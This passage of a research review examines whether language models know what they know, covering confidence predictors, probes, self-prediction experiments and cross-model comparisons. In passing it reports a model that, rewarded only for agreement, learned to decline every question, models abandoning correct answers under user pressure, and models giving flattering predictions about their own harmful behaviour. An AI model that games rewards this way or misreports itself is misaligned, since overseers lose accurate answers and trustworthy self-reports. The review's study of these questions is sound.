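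On LAMBADA, the same predictor gave low scores to nearly every passage. Its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%. Adjusting the scores could have corrected their overall level, but the AUROC of 0.606 shows that they also poorly separated the passages the model could complete from those it couldn't. Training on LAMBADA itself largely fixed both problems.

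The trivia-trained predictor was mostly underconfident on new tasks. Training on four tasks improved its ranking of GSM8K problems but made it overconfident about them. The GSM8K Brier scores mean little because the model failed most of the problems, so a predictor can score well by giving every problem a low probability. Larger models' rankings transferred better, but even the largest model needed examples from a task before its probabilities for that task were reliable.

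### Adding a source or a hint

P(IK) also rose when the prompt included relevant information, although the training questions had come without any. The 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18% for the question about the rodeo hall of fame, and 78% when Kadavath and colleagues put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Across TriviaQA, adding the relevant article raised the average P(IK). Short articles, where the answer is presumably easier to find, raised it more than long ones.

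This suggests that P(IK) measures whether the model can produce the answer from any information available to it, including the prompt. But the predictor may give higher scores whenever the prompt contains text on the question's subject. Testing it with an article about the hall of fame that leaves out the state would help separate these explanations.

An experiment with hints for GSM8K problems comes closer to such a test. P(IK) generally rose as the researchers revealed more of a correct solution, and it fell when they supplied a hint from a different problem. P(IK) was lower with hints from the model's own failed solutions than with good hints, but the failed solutions still partly misled the predictor. Both kinds of hint concerned the right problem, so the predictor was responding to more than the subject, though it couldn't reliably distinguish sound reasoning from unsound.

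### Asking without training

The most direct test of self-knowledge is to ask a model, without further training, how likely it is to succeed. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) did this with ten models on multiple-choice questions. Each model saw the question and options and had to complete the line "Accuracy prediction:" with a percentage. The correlation between these percentages and the models' accuracy averaged 0.04, which is close to no linear relationship.

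Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found much the same with open-ended questions. Llama 3.1 8B, apparently the only base model among the six they tested, gave percentages with an AUROC between 0.499 and 0.502 on four sets of factual questions. Values so close to 0.5 may mean that it wrote nearly the same percentage every time. The five post-trained models had AUROCs between 0.515 and 0.643 on TriviaQA, so most did a little better, though none was a post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B.

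The network's internal state contained much more information about whether it would answer correctly than its percentages did. The researchers recorded this state at the end of each question, then averaged the states separately for questions the network later answered correctly and questions it got wrong. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and a new question's position along that direction is its score. For Llama 3.1 8B, this simple linear probe had an AUROC of 0.804 on TriviaQA. It needed only about 160 examples to work fairly well, so training the probe probably located information already in the network.

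That information need not be about the model, though. A predictor that used only the text of the question had an AUROC of 0.852 on TriviaQA, higher than the probe's. Both scored lower on the other factual datasets, but the probe did better there, with AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.732 compared with 0.623 to 0.663 for the text-based predictor.

The wording of the request also matters. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models a trivia question in one context and, in another, "Do you know the answer to the following question?" The model had to reply yes or no without seeing its answer. The researchers scored the replies with a measure from psychology,

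d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

where H is the share of correctly answered questions that got a "yes", F is the share of wrongly answered questions that got a "yes", and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A model that says yes to 84% of the questions it gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong has a d′ of about 1, which the researchers call moderate. A model that says yes equally often in both cases scores 0, however accurate it is.

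The post-trained Qwen2.5 models scored 0.20 with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.29 with 3 billion, 0.64 with 7 billion and 0.90 with 14 billion. The largest could therefore predict fairly well which questions it could answer, without any special training. Size can't fully explain these results, because the older Qwen1.5 with 14 billion parameters scored only 0.21.

Park and colleagues also compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which gives a finer measure than the reply itself. For the three smaller Qwen2.5 models, the AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.68, better than we would expect from the percentages in either of the other studies. The studies used different models and questions, but part of the models' failure to state whether they know the answer probably comes from asking for a percentage and keeping only the one the model writes.

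Their appendix lists a d′ of 0.44 for the base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.20 for the post-trained version, although both answered about 43% of the questions correctly. Post-training seems to have weakened this model's ability to say what it knows. But this is a single small model, and 0.44 is already low, so the result only hints that base models may do better on this question than their percentages suggest.

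### What the trained predictor tracks

Yax and colleagues then trained their ten models to predict their own accuracy and examined what the models had learned. They used five dataset variants: science questions from MMLU-Pro and arithmetic problems, each in four-option and ten-option versions, and four-option medical questions from MedMCQA. They put each topic entirely in either the training set or the test set, so a model might train on surgery and psychiatry and be tested on ophthalmology.

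Yax and colleagues used a setup similar to P(IK), but with a LoRA adapter instead of full fine-tuning. They trained a linear output on top of the network to predict the probability that the original model gave to the correct option, which they call its accuracy on the question. On the test topics, the average correlation between predicted and true accuracy rose from 0.04 with written percentages to 0.73 with the trained output, and it rose for every model on every dataset. Because the prediction method also changed, the gain doesn't measure the effect of training alone.

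The researchers also measured output consistency, which they define as 1 − H/ln M, where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. It is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. If a model gives one of four options 97% and each of the others 1%, its consistency is about 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right. Its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

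For Qwen3.5-9B on the medical questions, the trained prediction correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), even though accuracy was the training target. A plot of predictions against accuracy is U-shaped. Predictions were high where the model consistently chose the right option, lower where it was undecided, and often high again where it consistently chose a wrong one, so the predictor greatly overestimated accuracy on many of the model's most confident errors.

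On arithmetic with four options, the pattern reversed. The same model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency, so the predictor could identify confident errors. The table shows the average difference between the two correlations for all ten models, which is positive when predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy and negative when they correlated more strongly with consistency.

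| Training data | Test data | Correlation with accuracy minus correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Science or medicine | −0.14 |
| Science or medicine | All five variants | −0.13 |

The likely reason is that the arithmetic test problems closely resemble the training problems. The test problems multiply a longer number by a single digit, while the training set includes addition and subtraction with single digits and multiplication by larger numbers. Yax and colleagues measured the distance between each test question and its nearest training questions, and found that predictions were generally closer to accuracy for nearby questions and to consistency for distant ones. The correlation between distance and this shift was 0.49, so distance explains only part of the shift.

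The order of learning fits this account. On science and medicine, the models' predictions tracked consistency early in training. With more training, the predictions tracked accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but not on the test topics, which suggests that the models had memorized how they did on particular questions.

Yax and colleagues also checked whether the predictor was simply picking up the answer probabilities, which the network computes from its last layer. They repeated the training with the output attached halfway through the network. The correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, and most of the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic disappeared. But predictions still followed consistency on science and medicine, so information about how concentrated the answers will be is available well before the last layer.

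The ten models included base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. On the medical test questions, average accuracy was 45.3% for the base Qwen2.5 and 58.2% for the post-trained version, compared with 54.0% for the base Qwen3.5 and 56.6% for the post-trained version. "Accuracy" here means the probability a model gives the right option, so concentrating more probability on the options a model already favors can raise it without adding knowledge.

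Training improved the predictions of all four Qwen models, but Yax and colleagues didn't analyse whether the base or the post-trained versions learned better. The near-zero correlation before training can't be due to the base models, because eight of the ten models were post-trained. But all ten received plain text without a chat template, which may have put the post-trained models at a disadvantage. The models were small enough to fit on one graphics card, and the researchers had compressed their weights to 4 bits, so larger models may behave differently.

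### Knowing one's own answers and knowing the truth

Yax and colleagues call consistency tracking a form of first-person metacognition, because the model uses information about its own state. They compare accuracy tracking to what an outsider learns about the model by watching where it succeeds and fails. This knowledge doesn't carry over to unfamiliar subjects.

Consistency can predict success on a new subject only if the model tends to be right when its answers agree. Calibrated answer probabilities guarantee this on average. The best forecast without an answer key is then the sum of the squared probabilities, which was 0.46 in the earlier example with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With four options, this sum is never below 0.25, its value when all four are equally likely. Qwen3.5-9B's trained predictions on the medical questions never fell below 0.25 either, although the model's accuracy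 was often near zero. We would expect this from a predictor that reflects how the model's answers are spread but has no information about which one is right.

Such a predictor could be perfectly calibrated and still miss every confident error, just as a constant forecast can be calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. Correlation doesn't measure calibration, so the U-shaped plots alone don't show how far the predictions were from perfect calibration.

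It's hard to see how a base model could do much better without outside evidence. If the network had easily usable information that its favoured answer was wrong, pretraining would have rewarded it for changing the answer. A myth the model has read many times can produce the same concentrated probabilities as a fact. Post-training could create exceptions by changing what a model says without changing what it has learned. But to recognise a sincere false belief, the model needs outside evidence, such as a graded answer or a source.

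Consistency can also underestimate what a model knows. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 200 answers per question and measured their entropy. On trivia, varied answers were a sign that the model didn't know. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, this signal became less useful as models grew, because larger models solved harder problems but often wrote many different correct programs. Grouping answers by meaning partly solves this problem, but a knowledgeable model can still look uncertain when a question has many right answers.

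Earlier, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) had also found, in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, that probes trained to predict a model's consistency detected wrong answers on new tasks better than probes trained directly on accuracy. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and trained linear probes to predict whether their meanings varied a lot or a little. The probes could do this from the network's state before the first token of the answer, and training them required no answer key. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to find because it is a property of the model, while truth depends on external information.

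Accuracy probes can still work well on the subject they were trained for. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' experiments, probes trained on trivia were close to useless on GSM8K, with AUROCs between 0.499 and 0.601. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes on maths problems instead. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K, the probe's AUROC was 0.778, compared with 0.537 for a predictor based on the words in the question and 0.62 for one based on the question's length. So the network contained information about its chances of solving these problems, which a probe trained on trivia may not find. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) combines a probe for consistency with a probe for correctness, treating the two signals as complementary.

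### Training the reply itself

Park and colleagues trained models to reply more accurately to "Do you know the answer?", without adding a separate output. Ordinary gradient training doesn't easily connect this reply to an answer the model gives in a different context. Their method, ESMA, makes many copies of a model and adds random noise to the weights of each. It asks every copy a question and, separately, whether it knows the answer. A copy earns one point for answering correctly and another if its yes or no matches whether it answered correctly. ESMA then moves the original weights towards those of the highest-scoring copies, and repeats the process.

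| Model | d′ before | d′ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 42.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50.4% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 69.0% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 46.5% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 53.7% | 55.6% |

The published rates imply that, before training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen predicted "yes" for 23% of the questions it answered correctly and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, these rates were 71% and 31%. This is a large improvement, but the model still predicted that it knew the answer for almost a third of the questions it got wrong.

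Training for calibration alone improved discrimination much less than ESMA did. When Park and colleagues applied an existing calibration method to the same 3-billion-parameter model, its ECE fell from 0.733 to 0.021, but its AUROC rose only from 0.601 to 0.640, compared with 0.755 after ESMA.

A model can also bring its replies and results into better agreement by changing the results. When the researchers rewarded the 1.5-billion-parameter model only for agreement, it learned to answer "I don't know" to every trivia question, which made its results perfectly predictable. With a lower learning rate, its d′ reached 0.65, but its accuracy fell from 42.9% to 35.7%. The reward point for correct answers removes the incentive to do this. The accuracy of several models still changed a great deal under ESMA, so their scores before and after training are based on different sets of right and wrong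 answers.

The improvement carried over to other datasets without further training. The 3-billion-parameter model's d′ rose from 0.27 to 1.17 on FreebaseQA, another trivia set, and from 0.19 to 0.60 on WebQuestions. On ARC-Challenge, where the questions require some reasoning, it rose only from 0.25 to 0.39. The trained model was also better at choosing when to reply "I don't know" in a single prompt that allowed this, a format not used in its training.

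To test ESMA on newly learned facts, Park and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on half of a set of questions about invented events, then applied ESMA using ordinary trivia. The model's d′ on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65, while its accuracy stayed near 51%. They take this as evidence against the idea that the model answers yes whenever a subject is familiar from pretraining. But the fine-tuning made half the questions familiar, and the 51% accuracy suggests that the test included both halves. The model could have done well by recognizing questions it had seen, without checking whether it could recall the answers.

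Park and colleagues didn't measure output consistency, so we don't know whether ESMA taught the models to detect how stable their answers were or to recognize the kinds of question they usually get right. Their score, d′, also corrects for a general tendency to say yes, but not for the difficulty of the questions. A model that answered yes only to questions that look easy for anyone would score well above zero.

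## Tests with a second model: is the confidence about this model?

A P(IK) predictor may have learned only which questions are hard for any language model. One way to check is to have a second model predict the first model's successes. If the first model has privileged access, meaning knowledge of itself that another model with the same outside evidence lacks, it should predict its own successes better than the second model does.

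### What difficulty alone can predict

Suppose models A and B answer the same ten questions. A forecaster who knows nothing about either model estimates the chance of a correct answer to each question based only on how hard the question looks.

| Questions | Forecast | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.9 | right | right |
| 5 | 0.5 | right | wrong |
| 6 | 0.5 | wrong | right |
| 7 to 10 | 0.1 | wrong | wrong |

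Model A gets five right and five wrong, which makes 25 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher forecast in 24 pairs and ties in one, so the AUROC is 24.5/25, or 0.98. Model B's AUROC is also 0.98. If model A had produced these forecasts about itself, we might have credited it with excellent self-knowledge, even though they contain no information specific to A.

If model A has some real self-knowledge, it might raise its forecast for question 5 to 0.6 and lower its forecast for question 6 to 0.4. The AUROC then rises to 1 when these forecasts are scored against A's own results, and falls to 0.96 when they are scored against B's. The changes are small because the models' results differ on only two of the ten questions. A small gap between predicting oneself and predicting another model can therefore reflect real self-knowledge, which is best tested on the questions where the models'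 results differ.

A gap can also arise without any self-knowledge. Model B may be better at predicting either model's results. Researchers can correct for this by having each model predict both models' results, then averaging A's lead over B on A's results with B's lead over A on B's results. A difference in general skill adds to one lead and subtracts the same amount from the other, so it cancels. The models may also have different evidence. If A has trained on a record of its own right and wrong answers, B has to train on that record too, because an outsider could learn from it, as Yax and colleagues point out.

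### Two base models with different reading

Kadavath and colleagues ran the test on two base models with 12 billion parameters each and the same architecture. One was trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single pass through that dataset mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. Each model was then trained on its own results to predict P(IK) for trivia questions.

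The models got many of the same questions right and wrong, so the researchers looked at the 650 test questions that only model A answered correctly and the 826 that only model B did.

| Average P(IK) | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| From model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| From model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model's P(IK) was higher on the questions it got right, by 5.5 percentage points for A and 6.8 for B. Shared difficulty can't explain this, because it would have raised both models' P(IK) on the same group of questions, and the two models had higher P(IK) on opposite groups. P(IK) therefore contained some information specific to each model.

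The six-point gap between the groups was small. Only one of the two models answered each of these questions correctly, so a good predictor would have separated the groups by much more. Part of the shortfall may be luck, because a question that a model answers correctly in half its attempts can fall into either group, and no one could predict which.

The result also doesn't establish privileged access, because each predictor had trained on its own model's record. Model A might have learned from its record that it does well on films and badly on rivers, and another model could have learned the same from that record. Kadavath and colleagues therefore trained each base model on A's record and, separately, on B's, which gave four predictors. The table shows their AUROCs.

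| Predictor built from | Predicting A's results | Predicting B's results |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| Model B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

Model B predicted its own results better than A did, by 0.026, but A predicted its own results no better than B did. Kadavath and colleagues call this mixed but encouraging. The models' average lead in predicting themselves is 0.013, and restricting the comparison to questions on which the models differed gave similar results. Each model may have a small advantage in predicting itself while B is also a slightly better forecaster, so the two effects cancel on A's results and add up on B's. The 0.026 may instead be due to chance variation in training. Four predictors are too few to tell which explanation is right.

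These two models also shared much of their training data, which made the test harder to pass because each model could predict more about the other from its own training. This test is still the most direct evidence on base models. Later researchers have mostly run it on assistants.

### Showing and hiding the answer

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, compared two assistants of similar size, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. Each wrote free-form answers to MMLU questions, and a judge model graded them against the answer key. The researchers then fine-tuned each assistant to predict its own correctness and the other's, using close to 10,000 graded answers from the model being predicted. The fine-tuned assistant answered yes or no to whether the named model would be correct, and its probability of "yes" served as its confidence. One version saw the question and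 the written answer, and the other saw only the question.

| Predictor and target | AUROC, answer shown | AUROC, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen predicts Qwen | 0.838 | 0.763 |
| Llama predicts Qwen | 0.784 | 0.732 |
| Llama predicts Llama | 0.788 | 0.747 |
| Qwen predicts Llama | 0.875 | 0.753 |

When the answers were visible, Qwen judged the correctness of Llama's answers much more accurately than Llama did. Whether a visible answer is correct is a question about the world, so a model that knows more has an advantage. Qwen answered 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 78.3% for Llama. Qwen also judged Llama's answers more accurately than its own, probably because it tends to judge its own mistakes as correct.

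Hiding the answers removed most of that advantage. Qwen then predicted both models' results better than Llama did, by 0.031 for Qwen's results and 0.006 for Llama's. A model's average lead in predicting its own results was therefore about 0.012, close to the figure for the two base models.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. They stress accuracy, reporting that Llama correctly predicted whether its own answers were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen did so for Llama's answers 78.2% of the time. These figures are weak evidence because Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted a correct answer would have done about as well. The AUROCs are more informative. They show that both predictors could rank the questions by how likely Llama was to answer them correctly, and that they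 did so about equally well.

The results are similar for smaller models. With answers hidden, the average lead was 0.009 for Qwen2.5-7B paired with Llama3.1-8B, and 0.005 for Qwen2.5-7B paired with Qwen3-8B. All three leads are positive, as they would be if the models had a little self-knowledge. But Xiao and colleagues report two AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B predicting its own results, 0.719 and 0.730, a difference as large as most of the leads. If these models have any private information about which MMLU questions they will get right, it adds too little for this method to detect reliably.

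The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B as a predictor on the records of eight models, with the written answers visible, on the assumption that most of the useful information is shared across models. It predicted its own results with an AUROC of 0.867, up from 0.835 when trained only on its own record. The combined training set was eight times as large, so volume may explain part of the gain. But the other seven models' records would have helped little if success depended mainly on facts private to each model. In a version that showed only the question and the chosen letter, deleting the target model's name from the prompt lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847.

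### Asking twenty assistants directly

All these predictors had special training, but a model might have self-knowledge that it expresses only when someone asks it directly. Moran and Whiting asked 20 assistants yes-or-no questions such as "Can you answer this without the context paragraph?" on six benchmarks. On questions of fact, the assistants largely agreed about which items were hard and differed mainly in how hard an item had to be before they answered no. When two assistants disagreed about an item, the yes nearly always came from the one that answered yes more often overall.

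Moran and Whiting then checked whether an assistant that says it can solve a problem does better on it than another that says it can't. The correlation was barely above zero for most pairs of assistants. The remaining correlation disappeared once they adjusted for overall accuracy, since a stronger assistant that says yes more often will produce one even if its answers don't track which particular questions it can solve. The link between confidence and success also collapsed when they removed the items on which all the models agreed, which correspond to questions 1 to 4 and 7 to 10 in the invented table.

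Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but only in pairs where one assistant was trained in step-by-step reasoning and the other wasn't. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models started solving it before they replied, so they were judging an attempt rather than predicting from the question alone.

However, a yes-or-no answer is a coarser measure than the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which many of these 20 assistants don't provide. The result therefore applies only to what the assistants say, and doesn't establish what an observer could learn from their output distributions.

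### Predicting what one will write

The results are quite different when a model has to predict its own words. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about replies they had not yet given. For example, a hypothetical question might contain a prompt asking for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji. The model has to name the second character of the reply it would give to that prompt, without reasoning step by step. If it writes "Togo" when given the prompt alone, the correct prediction is "o".

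Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first, and tested both on datasets left out of the training. Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted its own behaviour 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, correctly predicted Llama's only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. The average lead is almost 15 percentage points, and general skill can't explain it, because each model predicted itself better than the other model did. More training data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

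Another experiment suggests that the models' self-predictions didn't come from a memorized record. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fine-tuning data included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. This changed some of its replies to other prompts. On those prompts, its self-predictions matched the new reply 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time.

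The self-predictions were also fairly well calibrated. Suppose that, when asked to name an animal, a model writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A calibrated prediction of the answer's second character gives 70% to "a" and 30% to "e". On a task of this kind, training reduced the average deviation from the true frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7 for Llama predicting itself, but only to 21.3 for a model trained to predict another model. The training examples contained only the most likely reply, so the models could not have learned these frequencies from them.

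Binder and colleagues also found that models did not beat the simple guess when predicting features of their own long replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. The models had no advantage over a second model in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. In the conference version of the paper, Binder and colleagues (2025) add that a second model's failure to predict a fact doesn't prove that nobody could have worked it out from the training data.

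A model can have a lead of 15 points on one task and almost none on the other because the two tasks require different information. Suppose a model will answer "Idaho" to the rodeo question. To predict that the second letter of its answer is "d", it has to work out the answer and then read off the letter. Binder and colleagues suggest that it does roughly this, and call it self-simulation. To predict that it will be right, the model also needs to know whether Idaho is the correct state, which it can't learn by looking inward, as Binder and colleagues also point out in a footnote.

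Self-simulation should still help a little with correctness, because a model that could detect how widely its possible answers vary would have information that a second model lacks. The tiny leads in the correctness experiments may mean that different models' answers tend to vary on the same questions, so a second model's own uncertainty is nearly as good a guide. Fine-tuning on right and wrong answers may also have taught the models to recognize hard questions instead of using the variation in their own answers.

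### Rates of behaviour

Models can also be asked about their general habits. In the sycophancy test in *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), a model answers exam questions and the user then insists on a different option. The researchers measured how often the model gave up a correct answer in each subject, then asked it to predict those rates. They ran nine evaluations of this kind, on topics including bias, lying under pressure and exam accuracy. They tested six small or mid-sized models, and three frontier models both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries. The score is the correlation r between predicted and measured rates, averaged over models and evaluations.

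| What the model had to go on | Asked about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 when asked about AI agents in general |
| Its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28 from an outside model with the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 when asked about AI agents in general |

When a model was given only a description, its predictions of its own behaviour were nearly useless. Seeing the exact questions helped, but it helped just as much when the model was asked to predict AI agents in general. The model's predictions about itself correlated with its behaviour at 0.24 and its predictions about AI agents in general at 0.28, a difference within the margin of error. The average of the other models' predictions about themselves did better still, with a correlation of 0.35. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's predictions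 with every model's behaviour. The predictions correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that made them and at 0.25 with that of the other models.

On behaviours where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description gave more flattering answers about themselves, with rates averaging 15 percentage points lower than those they gave for AI agents in general. A shift like this does not make the answers more informative.

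These results have different weight on different evaluations, because a model can show self-knowledge only where it differs from other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of measurable variation that is specific to a model as

1 − (r_pool / c)²,

where r_pool is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r_pool is 98% of c, the share is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. That is roughly the figure they found for exam accuracy, since models largely agree about which subjects are hard. A model with perfect knowledge of its own peculiarities would have had almost nothing to add, so its failure to beat the generic question there says very little.

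The exam test is also the closest of the nine to P(IK). A further drawback is that success depends on the answer key as well as on the model's behaviour. The 4% is for whole subjects of 20 questions each. Two models can both score lower on law than on geography and still miss different law questions, as the two base models did in trivia, so there may be more to know about single questions than the 4% suggests.

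The bias test is more informative. Models make yes-or-no decisions about loans, jobs and parole for applicants of different ages, races and sexes, and about three quarters of the measurable variation was specific to the model. Predictions from the exact questions correlated at 0.26 with behaviour, whether the question was about the model itself or about AI agents in general. A model's predictions about itself still contained some information that the average of the other models' behaviour lacked, with a partial correlation of 0.15. Blandfort and Pawar say this could come from reading the items well rather than from self-knowledge.

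Larger models were not clearly better at reporting on themselves. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation for the frontier models' self-reports was only 0.02 higher than for the smaller models', although the margin of error was wide enough to include a moderate improvement.

### Can fine-tuning add the missing knowledge?

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. They use "base model" to mean a model before this fine-tuning, and their base models included ordinary assistants such as the instruct version of Llama 3.3 70B. The results therefore don't show what a model that has only been pretrained could learn.

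The test uses the tendency to say "yes" because this habit differs between models. On some questions, answering "yes" expresses agreement with a behaviour, and on others, answering "no" does. The gap between a model's rates of agreement on the two kinds of question measures how strongly it leans towards "yes". After training, the models predicted this gap much better on question categories left out of the training. For Gemma-4-31B, the correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.95.

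The training also changed the behaviour it was teaching the models to describe. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour, so it was still partly describing its old behaviour. Researchers who score such a model against the record of old behaviour it was trained on will overestimate its self-knowledge. They could measure the behaviour again and repeat the training, but each round might change the behaviour again.

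The gains didn't carry over widely either. Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama 3.3 70B in much the same way as Binder and colleagues had trained their models, and its accuracy in predicting features of a single reply rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. The average correlation between its self-reports and its measured rates of behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest, but haven't tested, that a feature of the next reply is already present in the network while it processes the prompt, so training only has to connect it to the output. On this interpretation, a rate across many situations isn't present in any single pass through the network, so training can only add it as a memorized association.

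### An overall level without the particular weaknesses

Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, distinguished whether a model knows how good it is overall from whether it knows what it is unusually bad at. They tested 27 open and 6 proprietary models that take both images and text, on kinds of task such as counting objects, reading printed text and solving visual maths problems. Before attempting each kind of task, a model saw a definition and two examples, and predicted how many of 100 new questions it would get right.

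The open models were mostly overconfident, and their predictions identified the harder of two kinds of task only 52% of the time, weighted by the gap in accuracy. Predictions based on the other models' average accuracy would have been right 94% of the time. So the models didn't know how they differed from one another, and they were also bad at predicting which tasks were hard for all of them. The text models' confidence at least followed a common ranking, perhaps because an actual exam question reveals more than a short description of a visual task.

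Kim and Moon then trained three of the open models to predict their own accuracy, and tested them on kinds of task left out of the training. As a control, they trained each model the same way on another model's accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points the average prediction was above or below the model's actual accuracy, and how often the model correctly chose which of two kinds of task it would do better on.

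| Model | Training record | Average error | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | +15.6 | 48% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Its own | +2.3 | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Another model's | −7.5 | 61% |
| Gemma-4-31B | None | +12.8 | 57% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Its own | −0.9 | 48% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Another model's | −9.1 | 63% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | None | +14.8 | 50% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | Its own | +0.2 | 68% |
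| GLM-4.6V-Flash | Another model's | +7.6 | 52% |

Each model learned its overall accuracy when trained on its own record, but learned the wrong level when trained on another model's. Qwen and Gemma were trained on a weaker model's record and became underconfident, while GLM was trained on a stronger model's record and stayed overconfident. Matching average confidence to overall accuracy is the simplest kind of improvement in calibration, and a constant forecast equal to the model's average accuracy would also achieve it.

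The choices between kinds of task improved much less. Two of the three models chose better after training on the other model's record than after training on their own, and none came near the 94% to 96% that using the other models' average would have achieved.

Kim and Moon also correlated each model's predictions with its actual accuracy after removing from both whatever the other models' average accuracy could explain. This partial correlation is positive if a model predicts that it will do unusually badly where it really does. For GLM, it rose from about 0 to 0.36 after training on its own record, and to 0.40 after training on the record of a model that tends to be strong where GLM is weak. GLM can't have learned its weaknesses from the other model's record, so the rise to 0.36 isn't good evidence that it learned them from its own. Each training set had only 21 to 25 kinds of task, though,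 which gave the models few examples from which to learn a pattern of strengths and weaknesses. They might learn more from a larger and more varied record.

Unlike the models' predictions, the probabilities they assigned to their own answers passed this test. Kim and Moon had each model answer five questions of each kind, without telling it which answers were right, and averaged the probabilities it assigned to its answers. Across the 26 open models in this comparison, the partial correlation between this average and actual accuracy had a mean of 0.26, and it was positive for 23 of them. Other models' answer probabilities on the same questions had a mean partial correlation of −0.01 with the model's accuracy, so the signal was specific to the model. The mean partial correlation was 0.12 for predictions made before answering, with a margin of error that included zero, and 0.13 for confidence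 stated immediately after each answer.

With all the questions of each kind included, the partial correlation rose to 0.36 for the open models and reached 0.78 for the proprietary GPT-6 Luna, whose stated predictions scored −0.03. The answer probabilities therefore contain information about a model's own weaknesses that is missing from its stated predictions, but an observer can collect it only after the model has begun to answer.

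## How deployed chat models state confidence and decide whether to answer

Developers have mostly not released the base versions of assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers can still test how well these assistants judge what they know, but without the base models, they can't tell whether post-training caused the results. Comparing assistants from different companies doesn't solve this, because their pretraining differs too.

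An assistant can state its confidence, but it also reveals some of it by which questions it chooses to answer. That choice depends on how well the model's internal signal separates questions it can answer from those it can't, and on the threshold the signal must reach before the model answers.

### One signal, three thresholds

Suppose a model with perfectly calibrated internal confidence is asked 100 questions. Its confidence is 90% on 40 of them, 60% on 20 and 10% on the other 40. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer earns nothing.

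| Answers when confidence is at least | Right | Wrong | Declined | Points | Wrong answers as a share of everything not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52 | 48 | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| 50% | 48 | 12 | 40 | 36 | 23% |
| 80% | 36 | 4 | 60 | 32 | 6% |

The signal is the same in all three rows, with an AUROC of 0.88. But someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the third model is far better than the first at detecting its limits.

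The best threshold depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Here the best threshold is 50%, so 80% is too high. If a wrong answer lost nine points, the best threshold would be 90%. The model with the 50% threshold would then score −60, and the more cautious one would score 0.

### The Delegate Game

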